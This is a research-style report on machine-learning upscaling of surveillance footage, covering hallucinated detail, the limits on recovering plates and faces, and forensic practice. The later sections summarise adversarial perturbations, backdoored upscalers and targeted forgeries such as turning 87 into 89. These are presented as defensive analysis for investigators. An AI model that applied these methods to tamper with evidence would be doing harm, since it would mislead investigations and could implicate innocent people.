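# Machine-Learning Image Upscaling in Surveillance and Forensic Work: Tampering, Misidentification and Safeguards

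## How machine-learning upscaling works and where it is used on surveillance footage

Image upscaling, or super-resolution, produces an image with more pixels than the original. Police officers, forensic examiners and members of the public apply it to surveillance footage because a camera that covers a whole car park records a face or a number plate with very few pixels. Since about 2014, most research on upscaling has relied on machine learning. Developers train a model on many sharp photographs, and the model then fills in fine detail of the kind those photographs contain. The enhanced image can look far clearer than the recording, but some of its detail may be hallucinated, meaning that it was never in the scene. A person or an automatic system that relies on this detail can identify the wrong person or misread a number plate.

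### Pixels, interpolation and trained upscalers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each storing numbers for brightness and colour. A 320-by-240 recording has 76,800 pixels for the entire view. A face forty feet from the camera may get only a few dozen, in an example from *AI Enhancement Isn't Assistance*, a 2026 column by anlen and Cizek on documentary film-making.

Footage can be hard to read for reasons other than too few pixels. Wang (2026), a support lead at a forensic software vendor, points out in *Beyond Blur* that two number plates may be equally unreadable for different reasons: poor contrast, too few pixels, motion blur, or something in front of the plate. Adding pixels cannot reveal a character covered by a tow bar. Other frames of the same video sometimes help, since they may capture the unclear parts again or show the covered part from another angle.

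Interpolation enlarges an image with a fixed formula that uses only neighbouring pixels. The nearest-neighbour method copies each pixel into a square block, while bicubic interpolation computes a smooth blend from the sixteen nearest pixels. Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* notes that screens often interpolate when they display a picture, and that correcting footage with the wrong proportions always requires interpolation. Interpolated images look soft, but every value in them is calculated from nearby recorded pixels.

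A trained upscaler adds another ingredient, namely whatever its parameters retain from other people's photographs. To train one, developers take sharp images, shrink them, and adjust the model until its enlargements come close to the sharp versions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution*, a survey that lists surveillance video among the uses of the technique, write the shrinking step as

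$$X_{lr} = f_{de}(X_{hr}, \Theta)\downarrow_s + \epsilon$$

where $X_{hr}$ is the large image, $f_{de}$ is the blurring or other damage (with settings $\Theta$), $\downarrow_s$ is the reduction in size by a factor $s$, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The upscaler has to run this backwards. With $s=4$ it must supply sixteen pixels for each one it receives, and many different large images satisfy the equation equally well. The training photographs, and the score that the developers chose to optimise, decide which of them comes out.

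### How the main types of model produce detail

The oldest type of model is trained to minimise the average pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the true image. This produces blur wherever the small image is ambiguous. Suppose a grey patch could have come from fine stripes in either of two positions, so that a given pixel was equally likely to be 0 (black) or 200 (nearly white). A model that outputs 200 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, or 20,000 on average. A model that outputs 100 has a squared error of 10,000 every time, so training leads to flat grey even though the true pixel is never grey.

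A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. One produces upscaled images, and the other learns to distinguish them from genuine photographs. The second network can easily identify smooth grey patches as fake, so training pushes the first towards crisp texture. In the example, it would produce stripes in one position or the other. Real-ESRGAN is a widely cited GAN for general scenes. GFP-GAN specialises in faces and uses a separate model of what faces look like, so it can turn a smudge into a complete pair of eyes.

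Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and teaching a network to remove it. To upscale a small image, the program starts with random noise and removes it in steps, using the small image to guide each step towards a picture that fits. Many of these upscalers build on existing large image generators, so they can produce a very wide range of plausible textures. Because the starting noise is random, two runs on the same image can produce different detail. Newer versions reduce the process to a single step to save computing time.

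The standard measure of pixel accuracy is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{MAX^2}{MSE}\right)$$

Here $MAX$ is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and $MSE$ is the average squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR means the images are closer. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats two images as visually identical above 30 dB, a threshold equivalent to a typical difference of about 8 levels in 255. This rule of thumb applies to whole pictures and can mislead badly in forensic work. If one character on a number plate covers 20 by 30 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 frame, and every pixel of it is wrong by 100 levels, the PSNR of the frame is still about 43 dB.

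A research competition from April 2026 gives a fair picture of current methods. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 31 teams separately by PSNR and by a perceptual score. Transformers, networks that relate distant parts of an image to each other, remained the dominant choice for faithful reconstruction. For realism, teams increasingly used diffusion models and a related method, rectified flow, often as a second stage that adds texture to a faithful first result. *TEASR* (2026), which presents a diffusion upscaler, also describes diffusion as having overtaken GANs on images with real-world damage.

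Some teams placed very differently in the two rankings. One was second for perceptual quality and twenty-fifth for PSNR, at 25.61 dB; another was fifth for perceptual quality and last for PSNR. Samsung's camera team, however, won both rankings, with a PSNR of 33.73 dB. Four of the six measures in the perceptual score use only the output, not the true image, so a model can score well on them with detail that looks convincing even if it is inaccurate. The test images were also clean photographs that the organisers had shrunk by formula, which are much easier to upscale than compressed night-time video.

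None of this shows what a given police force has installed. Users of commercial products often can't tell which type of model they are using. Upscaling is now built into many of these products, including Topaz Video AI, Adobe Photoshop and Premiere Pro, cloud services and consumer apps, according to anlen and Cizek. Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, told them that enhancement synthesises detail rather than finding it, and urged caution with forensic material.

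### The path of a frame

A shop's camera sends each frame to a digital video recorder, which compresses it to save space, permanently discarding detail. The live monitor may therefore look better than the recording, as the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, warns in *Best Practices for Data Acquisition from Digital Video Recorders*. When someone exports the footage, the recorder's native format is closest to what it first stored, while a copy exported over a network may have a lower resolution or fewer frames per second.

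In a laboratory, the examiner makes a working copy and computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. Matching hashes show that the copy is exact. Under version 1.1 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis*, which version 2.0 replaced in August 2025, the examiner next corrects problems with the file (such as wrong proportions), then problems from the camera (such as focus), and only after that works on the area of interest. An upscaler would be used at this last stage. The techniques version 1.1 gives as examples are older ones, including frame averaging, interpolation and sharpening.

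The enhanced image then goes to a recogniser (a model that identifies faces, objects or text), a human viewer, or both. For a face, the recogniser typically returns a candidate list, which ranks the database faces that most resemble the submitted picture. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition*, a document hosted by the US standards agency NIST, says that whoever judges those candidates must compare them with the original image, not the enhanced one. Finally, the results enter the case file, ideally with the original and notes on every processing step and its settings, so that another examiner can repeat the work.

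Many images never go through this careful process. SWGDE's guide to video analysis does not cover footage that officers process only as an investigative lead, such as a picture for a wanted poster. Quick AI tools are most tempting for this kind of work.

Some cameras sold as "AI-enhanced" use software to detect objects or actions in the video, such as a weapon or a punch, and raise an alarm. Such a camera can mistake a harmless object for a gun without any upscaling, so this report does not count those mistakes as upscaling errors.

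### Who enhances footage

Police forces enhance images routinely, though often with conventional tools. West Midlands Police (2023), an English force answering a freedom of information request, reported using the program Amped FIVE daily on number plates, on faces for recognition and on general CCTV detail. The features it valued most were frame averaging, colour correction, a deblurring filter, level adjustment and resizing, none of which needs a trained model. Greater Manchester Police (2026) stated in April 2026 that it uses no AI tools for image enhancement. Forensic laboratories use much the same software. In the United States, the State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Video Results* (2024) lists Amped FIVE and iNPUT-ACE. Defence experts can also run these programs, or a trained upscaler, provided they get the original file and not just a printout.

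Practice is looser outside the specialist units. Officers in League City, Texas, used a design platform's AI features to clear up a blurry booking photo before sending it to the press, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. In September 2026, a sheriff in North Carolina ended the use of AI on suspect photos after the office took down an altered image it had posted online, as Weston (2026) reported in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance suspect photos*.

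Makers of face recognition systems also offer image enhancement. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of pictures from the web, added tools to "deblur" photos and fill in the part of a face behind a mask, according to Biometric Update's 2021 article *Clearview launches facial recognition tools to deblur images and remove masks*. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* reports that the next version had more tools for dark and low-resolution pictures, and that about 3,100 American agencies were customers by then. How often investigators use generative tools before a face search is unknown, and NIST's document reports no research on the question.

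Members of the public can upscale surveillance images using only a chatbot. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in 2025, people uploaded the FBI's grainy stills of the suspect to xAI's chatbot, Grok. CBS News found ten posts with faces that Grok had generated, and *Computer, Enhance* describes the faces as looking nothing like the man police later arrested.

### Where tampering can enter

An attacker can interfere with the footage before upscaling, with the upscaling model, or with the output. The attacker needs quite different things for each.

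Tampering with footage requires access to the recorder, the network or the exported file. An attacker can edit the picture directly or, more subtly, add an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change computed to make a model give a wrong output. Choi and colleagues showed in laboratory tests that changes too faint to notice in the small image can ruin the upscaled one. The attacker usually needs a copy of the upscaler, or of a similar one, to compute the change. To prevent tampering, SWGDE advises investigators to consider disconnecting a recorder from outside networks before collecting its data. A hash computed at collection can reveal later changes to the file, but not earlier ones.

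An attacker can tamper with an upscaling model without any contact with the case. Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) point out in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* that users routinely download finished models or pay others to adapt them, and that an attacker who controls the download site or does the adapting can change how the model behaves. One option is to plant a backdoor during training, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern. The attacker must then also get the trigger into the footage. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues built upscalers that need no trigger and mislead a recogniser whenever a chosen kind of object appears.

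The output is the easiest target for an insider, since anyone who handles the enhanced image before it reaches the case file can retouch or replace it. The operator can also influence the evidence without doing either. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* explains that the same AI tool can give different results each time it processes the same video. Suppose each run had a 5 percent chance of producing a face that resembles a particular suspect. Twenty independent runs would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one such face, and the operator could file only that image without altering it.

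How precise an attack must be depends on the attacker's goal. A person who wants to hide needs only an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong or degraded result, because an unreadable plate hides them as well as a misread one. Implicating somebody else takes a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong result, such as a particular person's face. An attacker who wants to discredit a reliable recording may need neither, because visible damage or a second enhanced image that contradicts the first can be enough to raise doubt.

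Even without an attacker, a model can generate the wrong mouth or the wrong digit because the footage was poor or because its training photographs were unlike the scene. The League City and Martin County images both came from officers' own use of a tool. Experiments on attacks have to account for such errors. In the main test by Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, the recogniser gave the attackers' chosen wrong label to 4 percent of the relevant images even when the upscaler was clean, so only errors above that rate are evidence of the attack. In casework, there is rarely a clean run for comparison. Security measures against intruders don't prevent these errors either, so an untampered model can still produce the face of someone who was never there, even from a file with a perfect chain of hashes.

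## Judging what low-resolution footage can show

An upscaler that nobody has tampered with can still produce the wrong face or digit, because many different scenes would have produced the same pixels in the recording. The upscaler has to output one of those scenes, or a blend of several, and an examiner can't tell from the recording alone which is right. How much the examiner can learn therefore depends on how many scenes fit the footage and whether other information can rule some of them out.

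### Many scenes behind one image

Suppose a camera averages each 4-by-4 patch of fine detail into one pixel, and each of the sixteen points in a patch is either black (0) or white (200). Every patch with eight black and eight white points averages to 100, and the number of such patches is

$$\binom{16}{8} = \frac{16!}{8!\,8!} = 12{,}870$$

Averaging a four-by-four patch of eight black and eight white pixels produces the same grey pixel whether the patch shows vertical stripes, horizontal stripes, a checkerboard, or a black left or right half. There are 12,870 such patches, so two neighbouring grey pixels could have come from about 166 million combinations, even without counting patches that contain shades of grey.

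Most of these patterns look like random speckle, which real scenes seldom contain. Edges also tend to continue from one pixel into the next, so the surrounding pixels rule out many of the rest. This is why upscaling works as well as it does. But the remaining patterns can still differ in important ways. For example, the position of an edge inside one pixel may determine whether a stroke closes a loop and turns a 3 into an 8.

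In *Explorable Super Resolution*, Bahat and Michaeli (2019) built an upscaler that lets a user steer the added detail, while a fixed module ensures that the result, when shrunk, exactly matches the original low-resolution image. They tried to make the central digit of a low-resolution number plate look like each digit from 0 to 9. The 0, the 1 and the 8 came out with only minor flaws. The true digit was 1, but a reader would probably have seen a 0 in the output of ESRGAN, a standard GAN upscaler.

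An examiner can run a similar check by shrinking an enhanced image and comparing it with the original. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match proves little because all 12,870 patterns would pass. When Bahat and Michaeli added their module to an existing upscaler at four times enlargement, its average PSNR rose only from 30.30 to 30.37 dB, a reduction in squared error of less than 2 percent. Nearly all of the upscaler's error was in detail that matching the small image could not correct.

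Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality. If $S$ is some fact about the scene, $R$ is the recording and $E$ is an enhanced image computed from the recording, then

$$I(R;S) \ge I(E;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Training photographs tell an upscaler what faces generally look like, but they contain nothing about who stood in front of this camera. Processing can also lose information. Pekel and Kayitakire (2025), in *AI Super-Resolution of Satellite Imagery*, a European Commission report on checking farm subsidies from space, reproduce a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama in which he is still recognisable. The upscaler PULSE turned it into a sharp portrait of somebody else.

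Upscaling can help a recogniser without breaking the rule. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), a text reader's success rate on real plates rose from 1.7 percent to 31.1 percent after upscaling. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) explains how this can happen. An ideal classifier, which uses the exact probability of each answer for each image, gains nothing from processing. A real one is trained on a limited number of examples, and the paper proves that, for a simplified two-class problem, some form of processing always improves it. The paper also notes that processing can help a classifier that was trained on one kind of image and receives another, such as a text reader trained only on sharp plates. A better reading rate can therefore mean that the software now makes better use of the recorded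 pixels, and is not evidence that the upscaler recovered the missing ones.

### Averaging, picking and sampling

Suppose a blurred character fits "8" and "B" equally well, but 70 percent of the training examples with this same blur were an "8". A model that always picks the likelier character produces a sharp "8" every time and is wrong on 30 percent of those examples. The output looks equally sharp whether it is right or wrong. The model's preference for "8" comes entirely from the training examples. If the two characters are equally common on the license plates an investigator examines, the error rate for this blur is 50 percent.

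Other models handle the same doubt differently. If a character is 70 percent likely to be an "8" and 30 percent likely to be a "B", a pixel in its left corner has a 70 percent chance of being background (200) and a 30 percent chance of being dark (0). A model trained for pixel accuracy does best by outputting the weighted average, $0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 0 = 140$, which gives a smudge between the two shapes. *Hallucination Score* (2025) describes how a generative model can instead sample a single solution. In this example, it would produce an "8" in 70 percent of runs and a "B" in the rest, so its character would be wrong with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$.

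| Output | Wrong character | Average squared error at the corner pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of both | no clear character | 8,400 |
| Always "8" | 30% | 12,000 |
| "8" or "B" at random, 70 to 30 | 42% | 16,800 |

The blend has the lowest pixel error and is the only output that visibly shows uncertainty. Running a generative model several times doesn't always reveal that uncertainty. Bahat and Michaeli point out that GAN upscalers usually receive no random input, so they produce the same output from the same image each time.

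The sampler's squared error is twice that of the blend, and a theorem suggests that this doubling is hard to avoid. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) define a restoration problem's inherent uncertainty as the spread of true images that remain possible once the damaged image is known. They proved that if a model's output is perfectly realistic, its error must have at least twice that uncertainty. "Perfectly realistic" has a strict meaning here, which is that the outputs for each input must vary just as the true images do. The always-"8" model doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also concerns a statistical measure of spread, not the rate of misread characters. Still, it goes against the natural assumption that a more convincing picture is more reliable.

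### A definition of hallucination and its limits

"Hallucination" began as a neutral term in this field. Baker and Kanade (2001), in *Super-Resolution*, used "hallucination algorithm" for a program that recognises local features in a small image and uses training examples to sharpen them. Baker and Kanade (2002), in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, tested one on frontal faces and printed text. Its results were closer to the true images than those of methods that did not use training examples.

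In May 2026, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, gave the word a mathematical definition. An inverse problem is any task of working back from a measurement to its cause, and upscaling is one. Let $x$ be the true image, $f$ the shrinking step, $e$ the noise and $\phi$ the upscaler. The upscaler hallucinates a false detail $x_{det}$ of size $\eta$ if $x + x_{det}$ is itself a realistic image and, for every $e$ in some set of possible noise,

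$$d(\phi(f(x)+e),\ x+x_{det}) \le \eta \quad\text{and}\quad d(\phi(f(x)+e),\ x) \ge \eta$$

where $d$ is a distance between images. At least one noise value must also produce the false image exactly. In plain terms, the output is close to a believable picture containing something that was not there, and further from the truth.

Iagaru and colleagues' main bound depends on the set of realistic images that could have produced the recording, given its noise. If the two most different images in that set are a distance $D$ apart, no single output can be closer than $D/2$ to both, so every output is at least $D/2$ from an image that could be the true one. They proved that hallucinations of any size below $D/2$ are inevitable, for some true image in the set, if the upscaler's outputs are realistic, agree with the recording and vary little for the same input. An upscaler whose output barely changes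 with noise has the same problem. If outputs are realistic and agree with the recording, no hallucination can exceed the largest $D$ for any recording. A better model cannot lower $D$; that requires less noise, more data or a narrower range of possible scenes.

They demonstrated this on handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained the same network at three noise levels (0, 0.3 and 0.6 on their scale) and left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, they saw no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, even for the missing digits, because no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image. But the closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so a little noise made some of them indistinguishable. Hallucinations appeared at 0.3 and became more frequent and severe at 0.6.

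At the highest noise level, one 4 came out as a 9. Iagaru and colleagues then shrank that false 9, added fifty different samples of noise and upscaled each result. Every output was closer to the 9 than to the true 4. If an examiner reruns a tool and gets the same character each time, that shows the tool is stable but is not evidence that the character is correct. The experiment was small, and leaving out the 4s presumably encouraged this mistake, although the noise-free network restored 4s without trouble.

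The same work offers two checks that need no true image. One searches a collection for realistic images that could have produced the recording and displays the two most different. Any upscaler's worst-case error is at least half the distance between them. The search can show that a recording is ambiguous but not that it is unambiguous, because the collection may lack the right alternative. The search found no usable matches among more than 16,500 brain scans.

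The other check tests one detail at a time. An analyst pastes in an alternative, removes whatever part of it would show up in the small image, and looks at what is left. In satellite pictures at four times enlargement, Iagaru and colleagues could swap buildings in good condition for damaged ones this way, so no upscaler could determine their state from the small image. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the houses only blurred. Any upscaled image consistent with the recording must therefore show something similar there, so the analyst can trust that detail. This guarantee requires a known, linear shrinking step. Surveillance video has usually gone through compression, which is not linear because it rounds values, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. Newer tools such as *VHA* (2026) score hallucinations automatically, but without such a guarantee.

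### Are fifteen of every sixteen pixels invented?

Critics of AI enhancement often argue that most of the pixels in an enlarged image are invented. Enlarging an image four times in each direction gives sixteen pixels for each recorded one, so by their count fifteen of every sixteen are invented. Testimony in the Washington murder case *State v. Puloka* drew on a sixteenfold increase in pixels. Pekel and Kayitakire use the same arithmetic to explain why large enlargements are risky, noting that enlarging twenty times in each direction turns each original pixel into 400.

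The arithmetic is right, but bicubic interpolation, which examiners have used for decades, computes just as many new pixels. Depending on how the original and enlarged pixel grids line up, all sixteen values may be new. If computed pixels count as invented, so do most of the pixels a television displays when it enlarges an old programme to fill the screen.

When one recorded pixel is the average of sixteen values, fifteen of them are still free to vary, and any enlargement method has to fill them in. Interpolation uses only neighbouring recorded pixels, so SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* states that the enlarged image contains no data that did not derive from the original. It also states that enlarging adds no detail. A machine-learning upscaler's output also depends on its training photographs, so retraining it on different ones can change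 the output for the same recording.

Pekel and Kayitakire show that one commercial upscaler turned the straight rows of a solar farm into the soft texture of ordinary fields. They attribute the error to a shortage of solar panels in the training images, which is plausible, but they did not retrain the model to check.

Interpolation can also mislead. SWGDE warns that nearest-neighbour enlargement can make a round object look square, that bilinear and bicubic methods can add blur or halos at edges, and that enlarging an image ten times may spread a single pixel's value over a hundred pixels. These faults follow from a published formula, so another examiner can reproduce and explain them. SWGDE advises caution with machine-learning methods because their steps can be hard to identify and repeat.

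### Where real detail can come from

Several frames of the same scene can together hold more detail than any one of them if the image moved by a fraction of a pixel between frames. For example, a camera whose pixels each average two fine points records both the row 0, 200, 200, 0 and the row 200, 0, 0, 200 as 100, 100. If the camera shifts by half a pixel, one pixel covers the middle two points and records 200 for the first row and 0 for the second, which distinguishes them. A shift by a whole pixel only repeats the old averages. *Multi-Frame Super-Resolution Reconstruction with Applications to Medical Imaging (2018)* states more generally that the reconstruction is unique if the shifts are independent of one another and do not differ only by whole pixels.

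In *SuperF*, Jyhne, Igel and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from combining frames, using a method that fits one sharp image to all of them and needs no high-resolution training images. On simulated satellite pictures enlarged four times, sixteen frames gave 34.0 dB, against 29.7 dB for simple interpolation of one frame. The gain depended on aligning the frames. In a simpler version of the method, one frame gave 30.4 dB, sixteen unaligned frames gave 28.1 dB, and sixteen aligned frames gave 32.9 dB. On simulated handheld photographs, which were noisier, the full method's gain over interpolation was about a third as large.

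In phones, natural hand tremor supplies the shifts between frames. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a review of phone cameras, puts the acceptable alignment error at half a pixel or less and the practical gain from merging frames at no more than about two times. Surveillance footage is often less suitable for merging. A fixed camera filming a parked car samples the same points in every frame, so merging reduces noise without adding detail. A passing car provides shifts, but it may turn or blur, and compression may have discarded the small differences between frames that merging relies on.

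More frames don't remove the limit altogether. Baker and Kanade showed that at large enough enlargement factors, methods that assume only a smooth image give over-smooth results, however many noiseless frames they receive. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Limits of super-resolution*, puts the practical limit at about four times and lists the rounding of brightness to 256 levels as a major cause. At ten times enlargement, one pixel averages a hundred fine points, so changing one point by 40 levels moves the average by only 0.4, and rounding can erase that change. In *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion*, Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues (2025) found a way to exceed the usual small gains, even with motion blur, but it needs high-precision information about the motion, which an ordinary security camera does not record.

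A mosaic over part of a video can reveal detail in much the same way, because it averages moving content differently from frame to frame. In 2025 the developer Jeff Geerling offered $50 to anyone who could read a pixelated window in a test clip. TechSpot reported that several viewers sent in blurry but accurate reconstructions within 24 hours.

Knowing the blur also helps. If a lens reduced the contrast of a striped pattern from 100 levels to 10, software can restore it by multiplying by ten. This also raises noise from 2 levels to 20, so detail that fell below the noise stays lost. Training software on the wrong blur can leave the result blurry, as happened with ESRGAN on one real photograph. Bahat and Michaeli got a much sharper result by supplying an estimate of the actual blur.

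Finally, the examiner may know that only a few answers are possible. Bahat and Michaeli narrowed a digit from ten possibilities to three likely ones, which is useful even without identifying it. A license plate's layout can narrow the list further, and *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution* (2024) links following this layout to less confusion between letters and digits. If a blurred character could be "8" or "B" and the layout rules require a letter there, it is "B". That conclusion depends on the rules, so it does not hold if the plate is foreign or fake.

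*Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* reports that voting on each character across five upscaled images of a plate raised the share of plates read correctly from 31.1 to 44.7 percent. More than half were still misread, and voting cannot correct a mistake that the upscaler makes in every frame.

### Questions to ask before enhancing

- What does the case need to know? The recording may already show a car's colour or direction of travel, even if no method could recover its plate.
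- How many recorded pixels cover the smallest feature that matters? If the difference between "8" and "B" is narrower than a pixel, one frame is unlikely to settle it.
- Is this the original file, or only a compressed copy or a screenshot?
- Are there other frames, did the object shift by a fraction of a pixel, and did the camera really record them all? *PBSR* (2026) generates artificial extra frames from a single image and merges them as if they were a burst. Such frames add no observations of the scene.
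- Does anyone know the blur, or can they measure it from the same camera?
- Would interpolation be enough? SWGDE suggests nearest-neighbour enlargement for measurements and bilinear or bicubic for natural shapes, preferably by a whole-number factor.
- Which answers are possible, and did someone write them down before seeing an enhanced image? If two of them fit the recording equally well, the finding is "8 or B", however sharp the "8" looks.

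## Altered footage that misleads the upscaler

When a character in a recording could be either an "8" or a "B", slightly changing a few pixels can determine which one the upscaler produces. An attacker can search for such changes and make them before anyone enhances the footage. In laboratory tests, changes too faint to notice have mostly produced visibly ruined images after enhancement. Forging a chosen result is harder, but in one demonstration an upscaler turned an 87 into an 89, and all twenty viewers read it as 89.

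### Finding a faint change with a large effect

*When deep fool meets deep prior* (2018) described small images that look normal but mislead a classifier or a captioning program once an upscaler has enlarged them. A year later, Choi and colleagues attacked the upscaled image itself. Their goal, which later attacks largely share, was to solve

$$\max_{X}\ \lVert f(X)-f(X_0)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert X-X_0\rVert_\infty \le \alpha$$

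where $X_0$ is the original small image, $X$ is the altered one and $f$ is the upscaler. The expression on the left measures how far apart the two upscaled images are, over all their pixels together. The one on the right is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\alpha$ is the limit on it. With $\alpha = 8/255$, a pixel value of 100 has to stay between 92 and 108.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the scene really looked like, because the formula compares the upscaler's output from the altered footage only with its output from the untouched footage. But the attacker must work out how each input pixel affects the output, so a copy of the model is very useful.

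Choi and colleagues altered small images to mislead eight trained upscalers, which enlarged them fourfold. The small images showed no obvious change, but most of the enlarged versions had fingerprint-like patterns across them. Bicubic interpolation was far less affected than any of the trained models. ESRGAN was affected most. The similarity between its outputs from the altered and original images averaged only 9.57 dB over 100 photographs, compared with 14.59 dB for an otherwise identical network trained without a GAN. Choi and colleagues attribute this to GAN training rewarding crisp texture, which leads the model to turn faint disturbances into crisp texture too. Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable.

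In one of their variations, they computed a single fixed pattern from 100 photographs. It damaged the upscaled versions of all of them and also worked on photographs from another collection. The pattern was somewhat weaker than one made for a single image, but an attacker could presumably add it to every frame of a recording without computing anything new. In another variation, they altered only the middle of each image and found damage outside it, because the networks combine each pixel with its neighbours. A number plate's upscaled version could therefore be wrong even if its original pixels were intact. In *Using Adversarial Attacks for Localized Generation of Super-Resolution Artifacts*, Malyshev, Molodetskikh and Vatolin (2026) used similar attacks to place upscaling faults in chosen parts of an image.

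### Ruined output

Many upscalers enlarge by one fixed factor. An arbitrary-scale upscaler treats the picture as a continuous surface and can calculate the colour at any point on it, so one model can enlarge an image two times or thirty times. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for these models. The attack measures the damage at sample points on that surface rather than in a finished enlargement, so one altered image spoils the output at every size.

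On a standard set of 100 photographs, with an upscaler called LIIF, the altered small images measured 38.36 dB relative to the originals, but their fourfold enlargements measured only 16.62 dB relative to the normal outputs. These figures correspond to typical pixel differences of about 3 and 38 levels out of 255. The thirtyfold outputs were about as bad, at 17.75 dB. Even an enlargement of 1 percent, which adds only a few rows and columns of pixels, gave 27.10 dB, so passing the image through the model did much of the damage even with almost no enlargement. When Huang and colleagues weakened the attack by cutting the limit on pixel changes to an eighth of its original value, the fourfold output stayed at 35.77 dB, a difference most people would not see.

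They also ran the upscaled images through three kinds of automatic system. The last column below shows the drop, in percentage points, compared with normally upscaled images.

| Task | Clean, not upscaled | Clean, upscaled | Altered, upscaled | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs | 42.5% | 43.4% | 26.4% | 17.0 |
| Reading house numbers | 54.25% | 55.15% | 25.02% | 30.1 |
| Detecting faces | 56.27% | 77.00% | 19.99% | 57.0 |

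For faces, Huang and colleagues report a fall of 36 points compared with footage that was not upscaled. That comparison suits someone deciding whether to upscale at all. For someone who already relies on upscaling, the attack caused a fall of 57 points compared with unaltered upscaled footage. For text, the choice of baseline hardly matters, because upscaling improved results by only 0.9 points.

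The face test only checked whether the detector found a face in the picture, and did not involve identifying anyone. The table also leaves out the systems' accuracy on altered images that were not upscaled, and some of the loss may come from the altered pixels confusing the text reader or the face detector directly. Text-reading accuracy also varied with image quality, falling from 60.0 to 28.1 percent on the easiest images but only from 29.3 to 26.2 percent on the hardest. Poor surveillance footage may be closer to the hard group, where an attacker has less to gain because the text reader already fails most of the time.

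The most useful result for an investigator comes from a test in which 60 people judged pairs of images for quality. When they compared the small originals with their altered versions, they could not decide in 44 percent of cases, preferred the altered image in 29 percent and preferred the clean one in 27 percent, so they could not reliably tell which was which. When they compared the upscaled versions, they preferred the clean one in 84 percent of cases and the altered one in 12 percent.

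The alteration is therefore hard to see until the footage is enhanced. The damage to the enhanced image is enough to hide somebody or discredit a recording. It would not put somebody else's face or plate into the picture, and the strange patterns might prompt an examiner to go back to the original. But the viewers had a clean version beside the damaged one, and an officer who sees only the damaged image could easily blame a bad camera or a bad tool.

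### Forging a chosen result

To forge a particular result, the attacker looks for the faint change to the input that brings the output $f(X)$ as close as possible to a chosen picture $X^*$, rather than one that pushes the output away from normal. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this twice, limiting the change to 16/255, double the limit in most of their other examples.

In the first demonstration, they altered a photograph of a score card so that ESRGAN would change the number 87 to 89. All twenty viewers read the result as 89. The second used two neighbouring frames of a test video, one showing a man with his eyes open and the other with them half closed. Given a small, altered version of the open-eyed frame, the upscaler produced an image closer to the half-closed one. Ten of twenty viewers thought the eyes were closed, even though the altered small frame still looked more like the open-eyed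 original.

These two images were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds, and the attackers had full access to the models. Both targets were also very close to the truth, since a 7 needs little more than a closed loop to become a 9, and the man in the video remained the same man. The result is still worrying for number plates, where a recording often fits two readings about equally well. If an upscaler is already close to producing the wrong character, a small alteration to the footage should be enough to make it do so.

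Turning one person into another is a much larger change. No published experiment appears to have altered footage so that an upscaler produced a face or a complete number plate chosen by the attacker.

Someone who only wants to fool an automatic text reader may not need to mislead the upscaler. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) made small changes to images of printed words so that Tesseract, a widely used text reader, reported different words. Tesseract read one altered word as its opposite even after the image was printed and scanned, which suggests that such changes can survive some loss of quality. Pasting in altered images of single characters did not fool text readers that process a whole line at once. The paper also lists the attack's transfer to other text readers and its physical use as limitations.

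### A picture that changes with its size

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Attack*, exploited the same ambiguity in reverse by generating pictures that look like one thing at full size and another when small, such as a guitar that looks like a dog when shrunk. A diffusion model forms the coarse shapes of a picture early and the fine detail late, so they gave it one description for the shapes and another for the detail.

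The researchers made the pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank them to 64 by 64. The classifier gave both intended answers for 44 to 71 percent of the pictures, depending on which of five standard classifiers they used. They also made faces that resemble one public figure at full size and a different one when small, but presented these only as examples and gave no success rate.

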